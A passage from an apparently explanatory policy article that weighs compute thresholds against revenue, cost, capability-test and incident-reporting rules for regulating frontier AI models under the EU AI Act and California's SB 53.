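- **Transparency.** Regulators would monitor each important method as well as each company, since there will probably be fewer methods than companies.
- **Data.** Training on sensitive data, such as biological research, could trigger extra duties, or only approved researchers could have access to it.
- **All compute.** The count would include inference, and cloud companies would report unusually heavy use of a model.
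- **Information.** Governments could restrict the spread of new algorithms, though Caputo thinks this would seldom work and could easily lead to abuse.
- **Regulatory capacity.** Governments would hire more experts and develop cheap, automated tests that they could run on many models.

Dangerous use would be hard to detect from inference reports. Caputo suggests raising an alarm when a customer's inference compute exceeds the model's training compute by some amount. In the example above, a customer would need 1.2 billion long answers just to equal the training compute. A hacker who needed a thousand answers would use less than a millionth of that compute. Caputo acknowledges that dangerous uses may not take enough compute to stand out.

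The pretraining frontier hasn't clearly become crowded as predicted either, because pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. Caputo had allowed for this, writing that existing laws would probably keep working if companies found a way past the data shortage. The argument about RL and inference still holds because it doesn't depend on pretraining stalling.

### The case for a cheap first filter

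Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism. A threshold only decides which developers have to examine their models, and the examination measures the danger. Covering a harmless model puts little burden on its developer, since an EU provider can contest the classification and a small Californian developer has to produce only a basic report. For the few companies at the frontier, regulators can use the threshold to tell clearly, before training ends, whether a model is covered. Even Caputo expects that some form of compute rule will remain necessary, because spending a lot on compute is still a fairly reliable way to improve a model.

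The compute used to train known frontier models supports this defence. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is five times California's threshold and 50 times the EU's, and the leading models of late 2026 probably took more.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known exception. By the company's own figures, its base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. R1 still reproduced much of what o1 could do within a few months. A compute threshold that misses a model this close to the frontier needs to be paired with another test to catch such models.

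Compute is also a poor way to rank the models above a threshold. GPT-5, for example, may have used less pretraining compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. A model just over the EU threshold was trained with only 2% of Grok 4's compute, so the EU's presumption that it matches the most advanced models is now usually wrong.

Better algorithms will let more models fall below a fixed threshold. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by about the end of 2026. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the date would be in 2028. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

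### Which way should the threshold move?

Lawmakers can update a threshold, but they have reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Algorithms are improving, so a dangerous ability takes less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But chips are also getting cheaper, and more developers will be able to afford to cross the threshold unless lawmakers raise it. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, a run that costs $100 million today will cost about $44 million in two years.

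The answer depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models or all models above a fixed level of danger. Suppose the thresholds for both purposes start at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold that follows them reaches 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP after two years. By then, training a model with the original dangerous ability takes only 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, less than a two-hundredth as much.

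Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. On its own, this threshold would follow the frontier and fail to cover dangers that emerged in older models. Hooker would therefore combine it with an index of several performance measures, which could also detect improvements that took little compute.

Updates have been slow. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", but the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the version current on 27 July 2026. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can adopt them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) favours definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on timing and simplicity, which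 may be why it is hard to replace.

### What would work after an unforeseen jump?

Suppose a new training method suddenly makes models much better at cyberattacks, and neither regulators nor most companies expected it. The table compares how each rule would deal with the jump at a large company and at a small one whose model is below every compute threshold.

| Rule | Jump at a large company | Jump at a small company |
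|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Covers the model if its total compute is high enough | Misses it |
| Company revenue | Covers it whatever the method | Misses it until revenue grows |
| Training cost | Covers it if the run was expensive | Probably misses it |
| Capability test | Catches it if the test includes the new ability | Catches it only if somebody tests the model |
| Incident reports | Reveal it after something goes wrong | Reveal it only if the duty extends to small companies |
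| EU designation | Covers it if the compute threshold did not | Covers it once the Commission finds out |

Capability tests are the most direct measure of what a model can do, however it gained its abilities. But somebody has to choose which models to test and which abilities to look for. If the law required tests of every model, most of the effort would go into harmless ones. The Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first, and its own evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can examine a few suspicious models but can't search the whole market for them.

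A rule based only on revenue would work well for large companies, because it would cover a jump in capability whether it came from RL, better data or a method nobody has thought of yet. California's $500 million revenue test doesn't do this, since it applies only to developers that have also crossed the compute threshold. It is also slow to take effect, because a start-up whose revenue grows from $50 million to $600 million in a year doesn't become a large developer until the next year. A test based on training cost would react sooner, but it would miss much the same models as a compute threshold, because distillation is cheap.

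Reporting duties help most when they cover models that a company hasn't yet released. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could therefore learn of a jump before the public has access to the model. At the recent pace, the top score on Epoch AI's general index would rise by about 3.5 points between reports. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened. Developers below the compute threshold don't have to make either kind of report.

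The least burdensome improvement would be to apply the main duties to any developer that crosses either a compute threshold or a revenue threshold, instead of requiring both. Few companies are that large, and most of those building frontier models already publish safety frameworks. A small company with a breakthrough would still not be covered. The best legal tool available for that case is a power like the EU's to designate individual models, but it is also the slowest, because officials have to notice the model first. Rivals can catch up within weeks, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, so others may have the same ability by the time the Commission designates one model.
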